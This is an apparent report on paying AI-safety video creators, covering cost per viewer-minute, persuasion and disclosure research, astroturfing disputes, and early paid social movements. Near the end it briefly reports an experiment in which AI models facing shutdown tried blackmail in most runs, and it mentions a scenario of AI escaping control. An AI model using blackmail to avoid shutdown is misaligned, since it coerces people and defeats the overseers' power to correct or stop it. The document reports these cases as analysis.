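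Other estimates had similar problems. The study credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views for $500,000, but Trazzi found that the view count was for the institute's whole channel, including three popular films about weapons. The podcast itself had about one million views, which would reduce its views per dollar from 34 to 2.

### Minutes, views and actions

Michael Dickens, who wrote the Rethink Priorities review, doubted that the hundredth minute someone spends on a channel is worth as much as the first, so he ranked the channels by views instead of minutes. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, compared with 36 for AI in Context, 35 for Drew Spartz's channel and 7 for Miles's. When Dickens combined views and minutes in a geometric mean, AI in Context came first and Trazzi fell to fifth.

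Another reader asked whether it was better for 100 million people to watch a two-minute introduction or for four million to watch an hour-long video. The longer video would get more total viewing time, 240 million minutes to 200 million. But if the value to each viewer grows with the logarithm of one plus the minutes watched, as Dickens's idea of using logarithms would suggest, the introduction is worth nearly seven times as much. Abramovitch would still prefer the longer video if five or six million people watched it. He argued that hardly anyone does anything after a one-minute video, and that people often spend one to three years engaging with a subject before changing careers.

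Short clips might still lead people to longer content. In *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok*, Trazzi recalls the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel attributing 30 per cent of his podcast's growth to short clips. If clips work the same way for other channels, a study that scores clips and podcasts separately will credit podcasts with viewers the clips brought in.

Neither measure shows whether viewers learned or did anything. *Stop chasing views* (2026), by the founder of the course provider Lens Academy, advises creators to count actions, such as clicks on a link to a course or a petition. A request at the start of a video may reduce its audience but persuade a larger share to click, so the essay recommends maximising total clicks per month. It also warns against replacing a difficult, useful request with an easy one to get more clicks. The request it recommends most is to take an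 introductory course, which Lens Academy offers.

Counting the actions viewers take would change some rankings. The Siliconversations video that led to 2,000 emails to elected representatives had only 80,000 views. If it cost $10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, each email cost $5. A donor who wanted pressure on politicians might consider that excellent value, even though the video would rank low on total viewing time. But some videos matter because they start a slow change in viewers' opinions, which counting actions would not measure.

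A few communicators have tried to measure understanding or belief. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers and magazines, reported 254 minutes of reading per dollar and said that surveys had also shown changes in readers' opinions. He admitted that his audience figures, mostly from circulation data, might be too high. A director of interactive films asks people at the start and end of his AI workshop how important the AI revolution will be. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10 to 40 per cent. People may be giving the answer the workshop led them to, and he doesn't report whether they still believe it a month later. Still, YouTube creators could ask similar questions inside a video and would learn more from the answers than from view counts.

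### Polish or volume

AI in Context, the channel run by 80,000 Hours, was the main evidence that making many cheap videos was not the best use of money. Before the study, Chen might have guessed that it was. The channel's first long video was about *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive and escape control. According to the study, the video cost $126,000, including about $75,200 of staff time, while other channels were spending $10,000 to $20,000 per video.

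80,000 Hours published its own figures in December 2025, after a second video about the misbehaviour of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. It valued staff time more highly than the study had.

| | *AI 2027* video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

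Both results are far better than advertising, and viewers watched close to the one third that Abramovitch had assumed. But the team had expected only 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. Even at 50,000 views of the same average length, it would have produced about 3 viewer-minutes per dollar, less than half as many as a promoted video. A donor who approved the budget on those expectations would have taken a considerable gamble.

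It isn't clear how much of the video's success was due to polish. The team credits cinematic lighting, an engaging presenter and repeated testing of titles and thumbnails. But the subject was also popular. The BBC did unusually well with a video on the same scenario, and another YouTuber's version drew about eight times her normal audience. 80,000 Hours also announced its video to 500,000 newsletter subscribers, which few new creators could do. Higher spending doesn't always bring proportionate results. Rational Animations' videos are among the most polished in the study, but it had spent about $4.4 million and ranked eighth in viewer-minutes per dollar, with or without weights.

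A low-budget film can also get a lot of viewing time per dollar. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute fictional film about superintelligence, won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute and has had 507,000 views. If people watched a third of it on average and its full cost was $20,000, it produced 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. Its maker may have spent more than $20,000, counting her time, and most films entered for prizes get fewer views.

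*The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* (Singh, 2025) asked Manifund's donors for up to $55,000 to pay 100 creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers each. Singh expected about 275 short videos and 11 to 14 million views, at $4 to $5 per 1,000 views. He argued that small creators have more trusting audiences, and that giving many of them the same research to explain would show which approaches work. His first ten creators had already passed one million views.

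The projected price depends on most videos doing well. Singh would pay $100 for a video with anywhere from 5,000 to 50,000 views, or between $20 and $2 per 1,000 views. To meet the projection, the videos must average at least 40,000 views. If they did only as well as those from the first Frame Fellowship, which he also ran, they would average 27,000 views and cost about $7.40 per 1,000. The proposal had no pledges with six days left to raise money.

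*Plz Don't Kill Us*, a month-long bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026, pushed for much higher volume. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, nearly 60 creators lived there rent-free, with partial funding from MIRI, and had to post a short video every day, on almost any subject, or leave. One organiser hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would. It is not yet clear whether the bootcamp achieved this, because the organisers had not finished their review and Transformer gives no budget.

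Trazzi's Manifund proposal put TikTok advertisements at $5 to $15 per 1,000 views. To match that price, the bootcamp would need 67 million to 200 million views for every $1 million it cost. Most participants did not go viral. One video had more than six million views, but it debunked a common complaint about how much water data centres use, and others succeeded with jokes unrelated to AI. A funder trying to spread concern about extinction would have to give many of those views an alignment weight near zero.

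A clear advantage of making many videos is that inexperienced people get practice. The Frame Fellowship's organisers concluded in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that fellows should make more videos and test more ideas, because good results would follow. AI in Context would have struggled to do this, because each of its videos took nine to 11 weeks and the team found scripts the hardest part to speed up. It may therefore work well to find talented presenters through cheap videos and then feature them in expensive ones.

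### Past averages and the next dollar

Abramovitch and Chen measured the average return on money already spent, but a donor needs to know what the next grant will add. Suppose a channel has spent $200,000 and produced 40 million viewer-minutes, an average of 200 per dollar. If another $50,000 would pay for a better studio that adds two million minutes, each extra dollar buys only 40. If the money instead let a talented creator leave another job and publish twice as often, each extra dollar might buy more than 200.

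Liron Shapira, whose show Doom Debates ranked near the bottom, argued that the method is unfair to young channels because they pay for equipment and practice before they have an audience, and the study compares their first year with an older channel's first ten. Abramovitch replied that every creator expects to grow, and that relying on their forecasts would introduce bias. He recommended roughly that donors make a small grant and increase it if the audience grows, which could accommodate both points.

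A channel's very good early result is also likely to be followed by weaker ones. Dickens suggested trusting a channel's average less when it has made only a few videos. Chana Messinger, who works on AI in Context, agreed in September that its next video would probably do less well, and that video got about a quarter as many viewer-minutes per dollar.

Channels that fail also lower the average. If three beginners fail for every one who reaches 200 viewer-minutes per dollar, and all four cost the same, a donor who funded all four would get 50 viewer-minutes per dollar. This matters for Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, which advertised about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as an "opportunity for attention arbitrage". It planned to support 20 emerging creators for three months, and their results may be quite different from those of established channels.

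The estimates also come from people with a stake in the results. When Chen introduced the study to Manifund's readers in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, he said that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might run a creator fellowship at Mox. He and Abramovitch published their assumptions, which let critics find the mistakes, but a donor considering such a fellowship should still look for an estimate from someone who isn't raising money for one.

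### Buying an audience or building one

ControlAI's experience shows how difficult it can be to build an audience. Its own channel drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. The paid collaboration reached 1.6 million, roughly 200 times as many, and an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The newspaper does not report what ControlAI paid. At Spartz's estimate of $30 to $70 per 1,000 views for sponsorship, the SciShow episode would have cost $54,000 to $126,000, which works out to 14 to 33 views per dollar. That is slightly worse than AI in Context and Spartz's own channel in Dickens's ranking, but the sponsorship carried much less risk because SciShow already had an audience. The price could have been higher, since Spartz's estimate was for a sponsor's message and ControlAI wanted a whole episode on its subject.

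Building a channel costs more at the beginning than paying an existing creator, but it gives the organisation an audience it can reach again. The first two AI in Context videos gained about 247,000 subscribers, whom 80,000 Hours can now reach without paying another creator. When ControlAI pays for a SciShow episode, SciShow keeps the subscribers, so ControlAI must pay again for its next episode. An organisation with a talented presenter and enough money for several failures might reasonably build a channel, but one that needs a large audience before a vote in three months should probably pay an existing creator.

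### Whose attention is worth most?

The audience weight affects the results more than almost any other input, but it is based on little evidence. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, roughly 46 of them at Mox or a social event called Taco Tuesday, to name creators who cover AI safety. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. This is good evidence that Miles reaches technically minded people who might join the field. But as Trazzi pointed out, Miles started years before most of the other creators, so he has had more time to become famous among these people.

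Abramovitch considered weighting audiences roughly by income, which would give the average American a weight of about 7. He decided against it because it would be controversial and because he cared more about reaching a poor computer science student at MIT than a moderately successful property developer in Miami. Someone campaigning for new laws might prefer to reach the developer, since each has one vote but the developer may be more likely to know a member of Congress.

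The estimates are sensitive to this choice. The study suggests that the weight for an audience of only the American president might be as high as one billion. One minute of the president's attention would then be worth more than two and a half times the 379 million QAVM that the study's first estimate implies for Miles's entire channel. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel because heads of state watch his interviews, but Abramovitch left him out because few of those interviews concerned AI safety. Including him could have changed the top of the ranking.

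The weights also favour people who are easy to recruit over people who have never heard the argument. As a partial remedy, Dickens suggested discounting a channel's regular viewers. If its videos normally get 10,000 views and one gets 100,000, the extra 90,000 are probably mostly new people. By this method, a fashion creator who mentions AI risk once could be worth more than her low audience weight suggests. Avalon Warren, a participant in the Berkeley bootcamp, had more than 1.3 million followers for her posts on hair, make-up and clothes when she made a video about the attack on Hugging Face.

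80,000 Hours faced the same uncertainty when it compared its videos with its website. It thought an hour of video might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and may pay less attention, though they are also less likely to have found it otherwise. Its *AI 2027* video cost about 11 cents per hour watched, so enough video to match an hour of reading would cost between 33 cents and $33. The organisation considered even the higher figure competitive with its other programmes, but admitted it lacked good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed what they did.

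## Experiments and public disputes: do paid messengers persuade, and are they trusted?

80,000 Hours could count the hours people spent watching its videos, but not whether the videos changed what anyone did. Experiments get closer to an answer because researchers can show a message to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who saw something else. Such experiments have tested the effects of headlines about AI catastrophe, campaigning by scientists, and labelled advertising. A YouTuber paid by a campaign group to talk about extinction combines all three situations, so each set of results applies only partly.

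### Warnings and worries

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested critics' long-standing complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants much more in any case.

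A finding of "no distraction" is only as good as the size of the experiment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups of n people, by the usual standard of significance, researchers need the true difference to be at least about

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. With 1,000 people in each group, this comes to about 0.13, which is small. An experiment on that scale would probably have caught any substantial fall in concern about present harms.

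Warnings about extinction could still distract grantmakers, even if they don't distract voters, and surveys of headline readers can't test whether they do. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, argues in a position paper that the extinction scenario makes every other problem look minor and that funding reflects this. It cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research focused on alignment.

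Even a headline can raise concern, which is encouraging for advocates. But participants answered soon after reading, and a headline has no presenter whom they might come to trust or suspect over several years. People can also be concerned about AI without making it a priority. In September 2026 the pollster David Shor found that 64 per cent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to them. According to figures that Zvi reproduces, its importance rose as much in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning as it had in the whole previous year. No advocacy group had to pay Coxon to give that warning, but other alarming news was circulating too, so nobody can say how much of the rise he caused.

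### What campaigning does to credibility

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher, Myers, Vraga and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether scientists lose credibility by campaigning. They showed 1,235 Americans a statement by a fictional climate scientist, in six versions ranging from plain information to support for a particular policy. People found him about equally credible in five versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations, but less credible when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a whole did not differ significantly between the versions.

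With six versions, each group had only about 206 people, so by the formula above, the experiment would often have missed a penalty smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations. It rules out severe damage to the scientist's reputation, but not modest damage.

The nuclear result suggests that the policy matters more than the act of campaigning. Beall, Myers, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) followed this up in *Controversy Matters*, a study of 2,453 American adults that covered flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. A scientist gave only information, proposed an uncontroversial solution, or proposed a controversial one. Proposing a solution raised his credibility in some conditions and lowered it in one. His credibility depended largely on whether people thought he wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

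On this evidence, a computer scientist who asks for safety audits probably risks little credibility, while one who demands a worldwide halt to AI development may risk more. The risk to a paid YouTuber is harder to judge, because she usually has no scientific post to support her credibility and neither experiment told participants that the speaker had been paid. If credibility depends on motive, sceptical viewers will want to know about the payment.

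Coxon isn't on an advocacy group's payroll, but his finances still raise awkward questions about his motives. He left Anthropic before any of his shares there vested, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. At a Stanford event, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether keeping them undermined his warnings. Coxon replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

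Coxon's OpenAI shares would probably lose value if he persuaded governments to restrict the company, so his financial conflict of interest gives him a reason to keep quiet, which works against his critics' argument. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) found that even a convicted criminal could be persuasive when he argued against his own interest, for giving prosecutors more power. But audiences also punish hypocrisy. In *Statements About Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) found that people gave less credence to a climate researcher who reportedly used a lot of energy at home. Reich's questions were about this kind of inconsistency, and Coxon could have answered them more easily if he had sold the shares and given the money away.

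Other people doubted that his resignation was spontaneous. He had worked on the wording of his post with friends in a shared document and asked people in advance to repost it, according to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "Who is making us anxious about AI?" The post drew more than 100 million views. Elon Musk wrote that it seemed like "a setup" and later called it a psychological operation, though neither he nor anyone else produced evidence of one. Asking friends to edit and share a post is ordinary preparation, and it looked suspicious mainly to people who already assumed that somebody had paid for the post.

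### When viewers learn about the sponsor

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal, Boerman and Tarrahi, 2020) pooled 61 papers on what happens when people learn that content is sponsored. It found that disclosure makes people more likely to recognise advertising and resist it, and lowers their opinion of the brand and of whoever is presenting it.

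Most of that research concerned commercial products. Viewers might be more forgiving of a charity trying to prevent a catastrophe than of a shoe company, or they might object more to a hidden political purpose than to a hidden commercial one. The direction of the effect probably holds for AI risk, but its size could be quite different.

If disclosure makes a message less persuasive, payers have a reason to avoid it. Suppose a video changes the minds of 2 per cent of its viewers without a sponsorship label and 1.5 per cent with one. For the same fee, a payer who hides the sponsorship persuades a third more viewers. This can later harm other people too, because viewers who discover one hidden deal may begin to doubt creators who never took any money.

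### An offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

On 5 September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about being offered money to say that AI will kill everyone. The would-be sponsor had already chosen the wording and references, and she turned the offer down. According to Huxiu, she said that people were paying for both doom and optimism about AI, and that creators seldom disclose these deals.

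Huxiu names neither the sponsor nor the client behind it, and says that the offer left no payments to trace. No organisation has therefore had to defend the terms, and viewers have only Hossenfelder's word for them. Her account has some credibility, since she gave up a fee and had little to gain by inventing the offer. Huxiu also claims that the script specified how frightened she should look, but gives no source. That detail deserves no weight unless the messages or a draft contract become public.

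Fixed wording is normal in advertising. When a presenter praises a mattress, everyone knows the words are the manufacturer's. But a physicist who tells her audience that AI will probably destroy humanity is supposed to be giving her own judgement, so a sponsor who set her wording would be paying for the impression that she had reached that view herself, as well as for the airtime.

Another creator, Carl Brown of the YouTube series Internet of Bugs, did name a group, saying that ControlAI had contacted him about collaborating. After looking into it, he concluded that it seemed to act as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". That is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's campaign to prohibit superintelligence, which the largest AI companies are trying to build. He had better grounds for unease about its funding, since ControlAI's donors are mostly unknown to the public.

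The Future of Life Institute has been more open about recruiting creators. Its advertising campaign has a sign-up page, run by the public relations firm People First, that seeks builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. Huxiu reports that creators follow a common framework, revise their videos and receive a fee 10 to 15 working days after completing the job. They don't need a large following. This is closer to casting an advertisement than to supporting independent communicators, which is fine if each video is labeled as paid. Without a label, viewers would have no reason to think that a teacher talking about AI was part of an $8 million campaign.

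### Paid organisers and paid-for supporters

Soon after Irreplaceable launched on 28 August 2026, critics accused the campaign, which pays organisers $2,000 a week, of astroturfing. Astroturfing means making a campaign organised by a hidden sponsor look like a spontaneous movement of ordinary people.

The campaign wants AI development paused and AI placed under public control. It planned student walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Each paid organiser was to look after about a dozen colleges and also run a programme for online creators. At that rate, eight or nine organisers could cover 100 colleges, at a cost of $16,000 to $18,000 a week. The campaign's privacy page mentions an Education Fund and an Action Fund but no donors.

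Protos attributes the word "astroturfing" to one unnamed sceptic and includes no reply from Irreplaceable. Its article is openly hostile and devotes some space to the crimes of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had no reported part in the campaign. But it does establish a connection with the Center for AI Safety, where the Irreplaceable strategist Jeremy Ornstein also works. The day before the launch, the founder of a fellowship for AI safety communicators publicly described Irreplaceable as originating from the center. Anyone who saw that announcement knew where the campaign came from, but not who was paying for it.

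Paying organisers does not make a movement fake, just as it does not make a trade union fake. The students' own commitment is a better test. If thousands of them walk out of class without being paid, their anger is real, whoever funded the organising. They might still want to know who the funders were before joining, and Irreplaceable could answer most of its critics by publishing a list of donors.

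Build American AI, a pro-industry nonprofit that opposes strict regulation, claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help America "beat China" by leaving their contact details, or roughly $1 to $1.20 per name. The group does not have to disclose its donors, but election records show that it received $500,000 from Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes regulation. Neither organisation answered Transformer's questions about the campaign.

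Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". Filling in a form after seeing an advertisement shows much less commitment than organising a student walkout. The list could still be useful in Washington. Transformer compares it to Stand With Crypto. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created that group, which helped politicians present the industry's demands as the wishes of "crypto voters". Public First Action has a similar difficulty, because it campaigns against "Big Tech" and its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion.

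### Five thousand dollars a video

Build American AI also paid for individual videos. Huxiu, citing *WIRED*, reports that it offered TikTok creators with medium-sized audiences $5,000 each to deliver a supplied script saying that safety regulation would make America lose the technology race. Payment came within days of posting. By comparison, Akshyae Singh's proposed programme for creators on the safety side would have paid $100 for a short video with up to 50,000 views.

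Leading the Future claimed more than $140 million in donations and pledges, and had $51 million in cash in April 2026. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI told *WIRED* that the company had no organisational connection with the super PAC and had given it no money. That may be true, but a viewer could not learn from it whether people with a stake in OpenAI were paying for the video.

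On 16 November 2026, Model Republic published a larger investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* It concluded that over 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. It found at least two dozen campaigns. Many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" or defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, and most of the others opposed regulation in some way. Three of the promoted articles favoured caution or safety.

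The investigator, Philip Dowdell, examined the links. Clicking one usually sent the reader through mycreator.studio, with a code for the influencer and the campaign, before opening the article. Many ended in a tag naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. *WIRED* had identified another of the firm's link addresses in 2022, and those links had also passed through mycreator.studio. Under an old version of its terms, Urban Legend paid creators for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. One influencer who had shared more than 100 of the links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer" with the firm.

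This is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns. The evidence that it paid for each post is less direct, because an influencer whose link nobody clicked might have earned nothing. The links don't identify the clients, so a campaign that helps Nvidia could have come from Nvidia, an investor or a political group that agrees with it. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, but most had no label. Urban Legend declined to comment.

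Some of the articles may have been advertisements too. The website Trending Politics had filed four of the five pieces it contributed as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". A reader could therefore follow an unlabelled paid post to a paid article and believe that two people had independently reached the same view.

Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns on the conduct of AI companies and also pays for messages. The journalist Leighton Woodhouse makes YouTube videos for it, as he says at the start of *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, which introduces his first video, on the risk of extinction. The Midas Project is likely to look harder at its opponents' influencers than at its allies'. But it published the data behind the investigation, so readers can follow the links themselves, and it reported the three campaigns on its own side.

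Another investigation has a similar connection, as Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, wrote *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* with the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz. (A sockpuppet is an account with a false identity.) They linked Leading the Future to several accounts that mocked its opponents with crude memes. One of these, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers in July 2025. In October it began quarrelling with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed convert to AI scepticism. Both accounts had started posting about AI on the same day that month. The timing does not prove who ran the accounts, but a staged argument between two invented people would mislead viewers far more than an unlabelled advertisement.

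### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks's phrase for the groups that warn about AI combines three accusations that he and his allies make: a few donors coordinate the groups, the fear they spread is artificial, and the regulation they want would favour Anthropic.

The charge of coordination has some support. The Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time it worked on SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill. It set up a separate lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, including the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. A critical article in From the New World says the center drafted the bill "in all but name". In June 2026 the center advertised for a social media manager, at $120,000 to $160,000 a year, to recruit creators and people who cut long videos into clips. The advertisement called this building "the amplifier network",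 Huxiu reports.

After Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its departure from its nonprofit mission, several nonprofits opposed the company's restructuring, and OpenAI sent some of them subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the timing of their opposition looked suspicious, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. One of the nonprofits, Encode, had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. However, groups that share a view can oppose the same company without anyone directing them. A nonprofit that has to answer a subpoena may also become more cautious about criticising the company.

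Zvi disputes the claim that warnings are marketing, arguing that AI companies discourage their own employees from talking about extinction. If the companies wanted to spread the fear, he argues, their most worried employees would not keep having to resign before they could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo worries that some advocates are too close to the companies, but he also denies that these advocates are trying to help the companies.

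Zvi's argument is good evidence that the companies are not directing the warnings. It does not rule out that Anthropic would gain from regulation, and Anthropic's funding of Public First Action gives critics a fair reason to ask. Whether it would gain depends largely on what a campaign demands. Strict licensing could burden a small competitor more than a large company with a legal department, while a ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic along with everybody else. An accusation that fits a campaign for licensing therefore does not automatically apply to ControlAI, which wants a ban.

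The claim that the fear is artificial is the weakest of the three. An NBC poll found that 70 per cent of American adults were more worried than excited about AI, and people have their own reasons to worry, such as their jobs and their children. Huxiu, which thinks both sides manipulate the public, argues more carefully that a message can mislead even if everything in it is true. Its example is a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which some AI models facing shutdown tried blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs. None did in a comparison without the threat or a conflict of goals. Headlines and short videos repeated the 96 per cent figure but left out the comparison. Nobody had to pay for this, because the more frightening figure also attracts more viewers.

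### Supported speech and bought speech

A donor can keep a communicator at work without deciding what she says. In practice, the difference between supporting her speech and buying it depends on four conditions:

- **Disclosure:** viewers can learn who paid from the video itself.
- **Control of the script:** the creator decides what to say, although the payer may point out errors.
- **Freedom to disagree:** she can contradict the payer in public and still receive the agreed fee.
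- **Many payers:** she could lose this one and carry on working.

Disclosure cannot make up for the other three. If a creator reads out a sponsor's script under a clear label, viewers aren't deceived about the money, but they learn only what the sponsor thinks. Viewers can also miss the label. According to Google, YouTube displays a message for the first ten seconds of a video that its creator has marked as containing paid promotion, so someone who looks away or sees only a clip will miss it.

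Income from many sources protects the other conditions, because a creator who can afford to refuse a contract can bargain over its terms. Techlore, a privacy channel, earns money from memberships, courses, advertising and sponsorship. Its *Sponsor & Affiliate Protocols* describes members' contributions as the backbone of the channel's independence, since they let it turn down sponsors whose values it does not share.

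Even creators who meet all four conditions can together give the public a misleading picture of what presenters think. If 30 of 100 science presenters think AI could cause extinction and 70 do not, a campaign could sponsor only the 30 and let them say whatever they like. Each would be sincere, but the public would hear 30 well-funded warnings and very little from the other 70. The same happens when the AI industry sponsors only optimists. Viewers can allow for this only if they know how a sponsor chooses its creators, so funders have good reason to publish their selection criteria as well as their grants.

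ControlAI's sponsorship of Hank Green's SciShow is a useful test because much is known about Green's opinions. The episode, *We've Lost Control of AI*, warned of catastrophe and directed viewers to ControlAI's campaign tools. A hostile essay, fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), objected that the video "itself is the advertisement", unlike an ordinary programme with a sponsor's break in the middle.

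The objection is fair as a description. Google's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements*, which explains YouTube's rules, distinguishes sponsorships from paid placements. A sponsor typically finances a video without having its message built into the content, while a paid placement includes the payer's "brand, message, or product" directly. By those definitions, which were written with businesses in mind, the SciShow episode looks more like a placement. ControlAI's role was public, and critics could name it within weeks, but viewers who wanted to know who funds ControlAI would have found very little.

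The contract is not public, so outsiders can't say who controlled the script. Green read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk almost word for word but left out "extinction", and the video's description avoided the word too. The essay suggests this was a trick to worry viewers just enough to make them click. But ControlAI had refused to drop the word for members of parliament, and it expects its outreach staff to keep creators' videos on the subject. More likely, Green or his team softened the script and ControlAI accepted the change, which would suggest that SciShow had real control.

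(The essay also claims that no Nobel laureates signed the statement and that Green had confused it with another document. In fact Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it in 2023 and won Nobel Prizes the following year.)

Green was clearly free to disagree. In a statement for a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said he leaned towards finding the idea of extinction silly, and he pointed to unsponsored interviews on his own channel with critics of AI companies' hype and with Nate Soares of MIRI. But someone who watched only the SciShow episode would have heard a trusted presenter give a serious warning without learning that he personally doubted its most extreme form. If he already had those doubts, a sentence about them in the episode would have made ControlAI's message somewhat less persuasive but given viewers a much better idea of what they were watching.

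He easily meets the last condition. His channels have about 32 million subscribers combined, and losing ControlAI's fee would have made little difference to him. A new creator with one grant and 5,000 followers might have accepted the same terms for different reasons.

Green's reputation did suffer in 2026, but no sponsor was involved. In late July fans noticed an odd phrase in one of his videos and criticised him for using AI to help write the script. He apologised and said he would produce less, Fortune (2026) reported. Many viewers felt betrayed and began to question his earlier work, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), and he published a policy on his future use of AI. His viewers were angry because they had believed the words were his, so a creator who reads a sponsor's script might face a similar reaction.

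## Historical comparison: how other causes paid for public advocates

By the early 1970s, Americans were making careers out of public causes. Campaigns on civil rights, poverty and consumer safety had offices and paid staff, and social scientists were beginning to study where the money came from and what effect it had.

### Campaigning becomes a job

In *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, McCarthy and Zald (1973) argued that many American campaigns no longer fit sociologists' usual picture of a movement, in which people with a shared grievance supply their own money, labour and leaders. In what they called a professional social movement, the leaders work full time, much of the money comes from outside the aggrieved group, and the members are few or exist only on paper. The leaders still present themselves as speaking for a large constituency. One example was a board of inquiry into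 hunger in the United States, which had union and foundation money, a skilled staff and plenty of television coverage, but no mass participation by hungry people.

McCarthy and Zald traced the money through foundation grants of $10,000 or more listed in a trade journal. Grants for "social participation", which included community groups and civil rights organisations, rose from $3.7 million in 1962 to $54.9 million in 1969, from 1.1 to 8.1 per cent of the total. They could not tell exactly how much of this went to movement organisations and called much of their argument speculative.

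A US federal programme of legal services for the poor employed 1,200 lawyers in 1967 and roughly 2,000 in 1969, and some of them organised tenants and consumers as well as taking cases. McCarthy and Zald contrast this with the 1930s, when "saintliness was required" of anyone who wanted to campaign full time. Full-time advocacy could still pay poorly, however. In 1971, a lawyer at Ralph Nader's Public Interest Research Group earned $4,500 a year, roughly $35,000 in today's money.

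These careers depended on money that came and went as foundations and donors took up new issues. McCarthy and Zald expected staff to move between organisations and cities through a national network of contacts. A Frame fellow who goes from an FLI grant to a ControlAI contract has much the same career. According to *Soc 924*, an annotated reading list for sociology students, Dana Fisher interviewed people paid to collect donations door to door and concluded that their employers quickly wore out idealistic young people.

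Common Cause, a citizens' lobby founded by a former cabinet secretary, raised money from both wealthy backers and small donors. The wealthy backers reportedly gave $250,000, and heavy advertising and mailing brought in 108,000 members at $15 a year. If they all paid, their dues came to $1.62 million, enough to cover most of the budget of an organisation with about 30 professional staff, or one for every 3,600 members. Members had little say over policy other than by withholding their dues. An AI risk group could copy this model, but it would first have to find out how many people with no connection to the group would pay to support its public warnings.

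McCarthy and Zald also anticipated an accusation that David Sacks now makes about AI. They suggested that "the definition of grievances will expand to meet the funds and support personnel available". If donors offer money for work on a problem, clever people will describe more things as examples of it. McCarthy and Zald thought professional campaigners usually publicised real grievances, but allowed that some might invent them. They noted that conservatives had long used talk of outside money to dismiss movements, and thought the conservatives were partly right about the money.

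### Who pays to start a group

Washington had many groups devoted to public causes by 1980, although Mancur Olson's theory of public goods predicts that such groups should be rare. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, surveyed national membership groups to find out how this had happened. He delivered questionnaires to 913 groups and got usable replies from 564, or about 62 per cent. He separated citizen groups, which anyone could join, from groups based on an occupation.

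| Type of group | Had outside money to start | Income from members, 1980 | Income from outside gifts and grants, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen groups | 89% | 47% | 43% |
| Occupations in the nonprofit and public sector | 60% | 63% | 24% |
| Occupations in both sectors | 56% | 74% | 19% |
| Occupations in business | 34% | 89% | 3% |

(Income from members includes publications and conference fees. The rest came from investments, sales and similar sources.)

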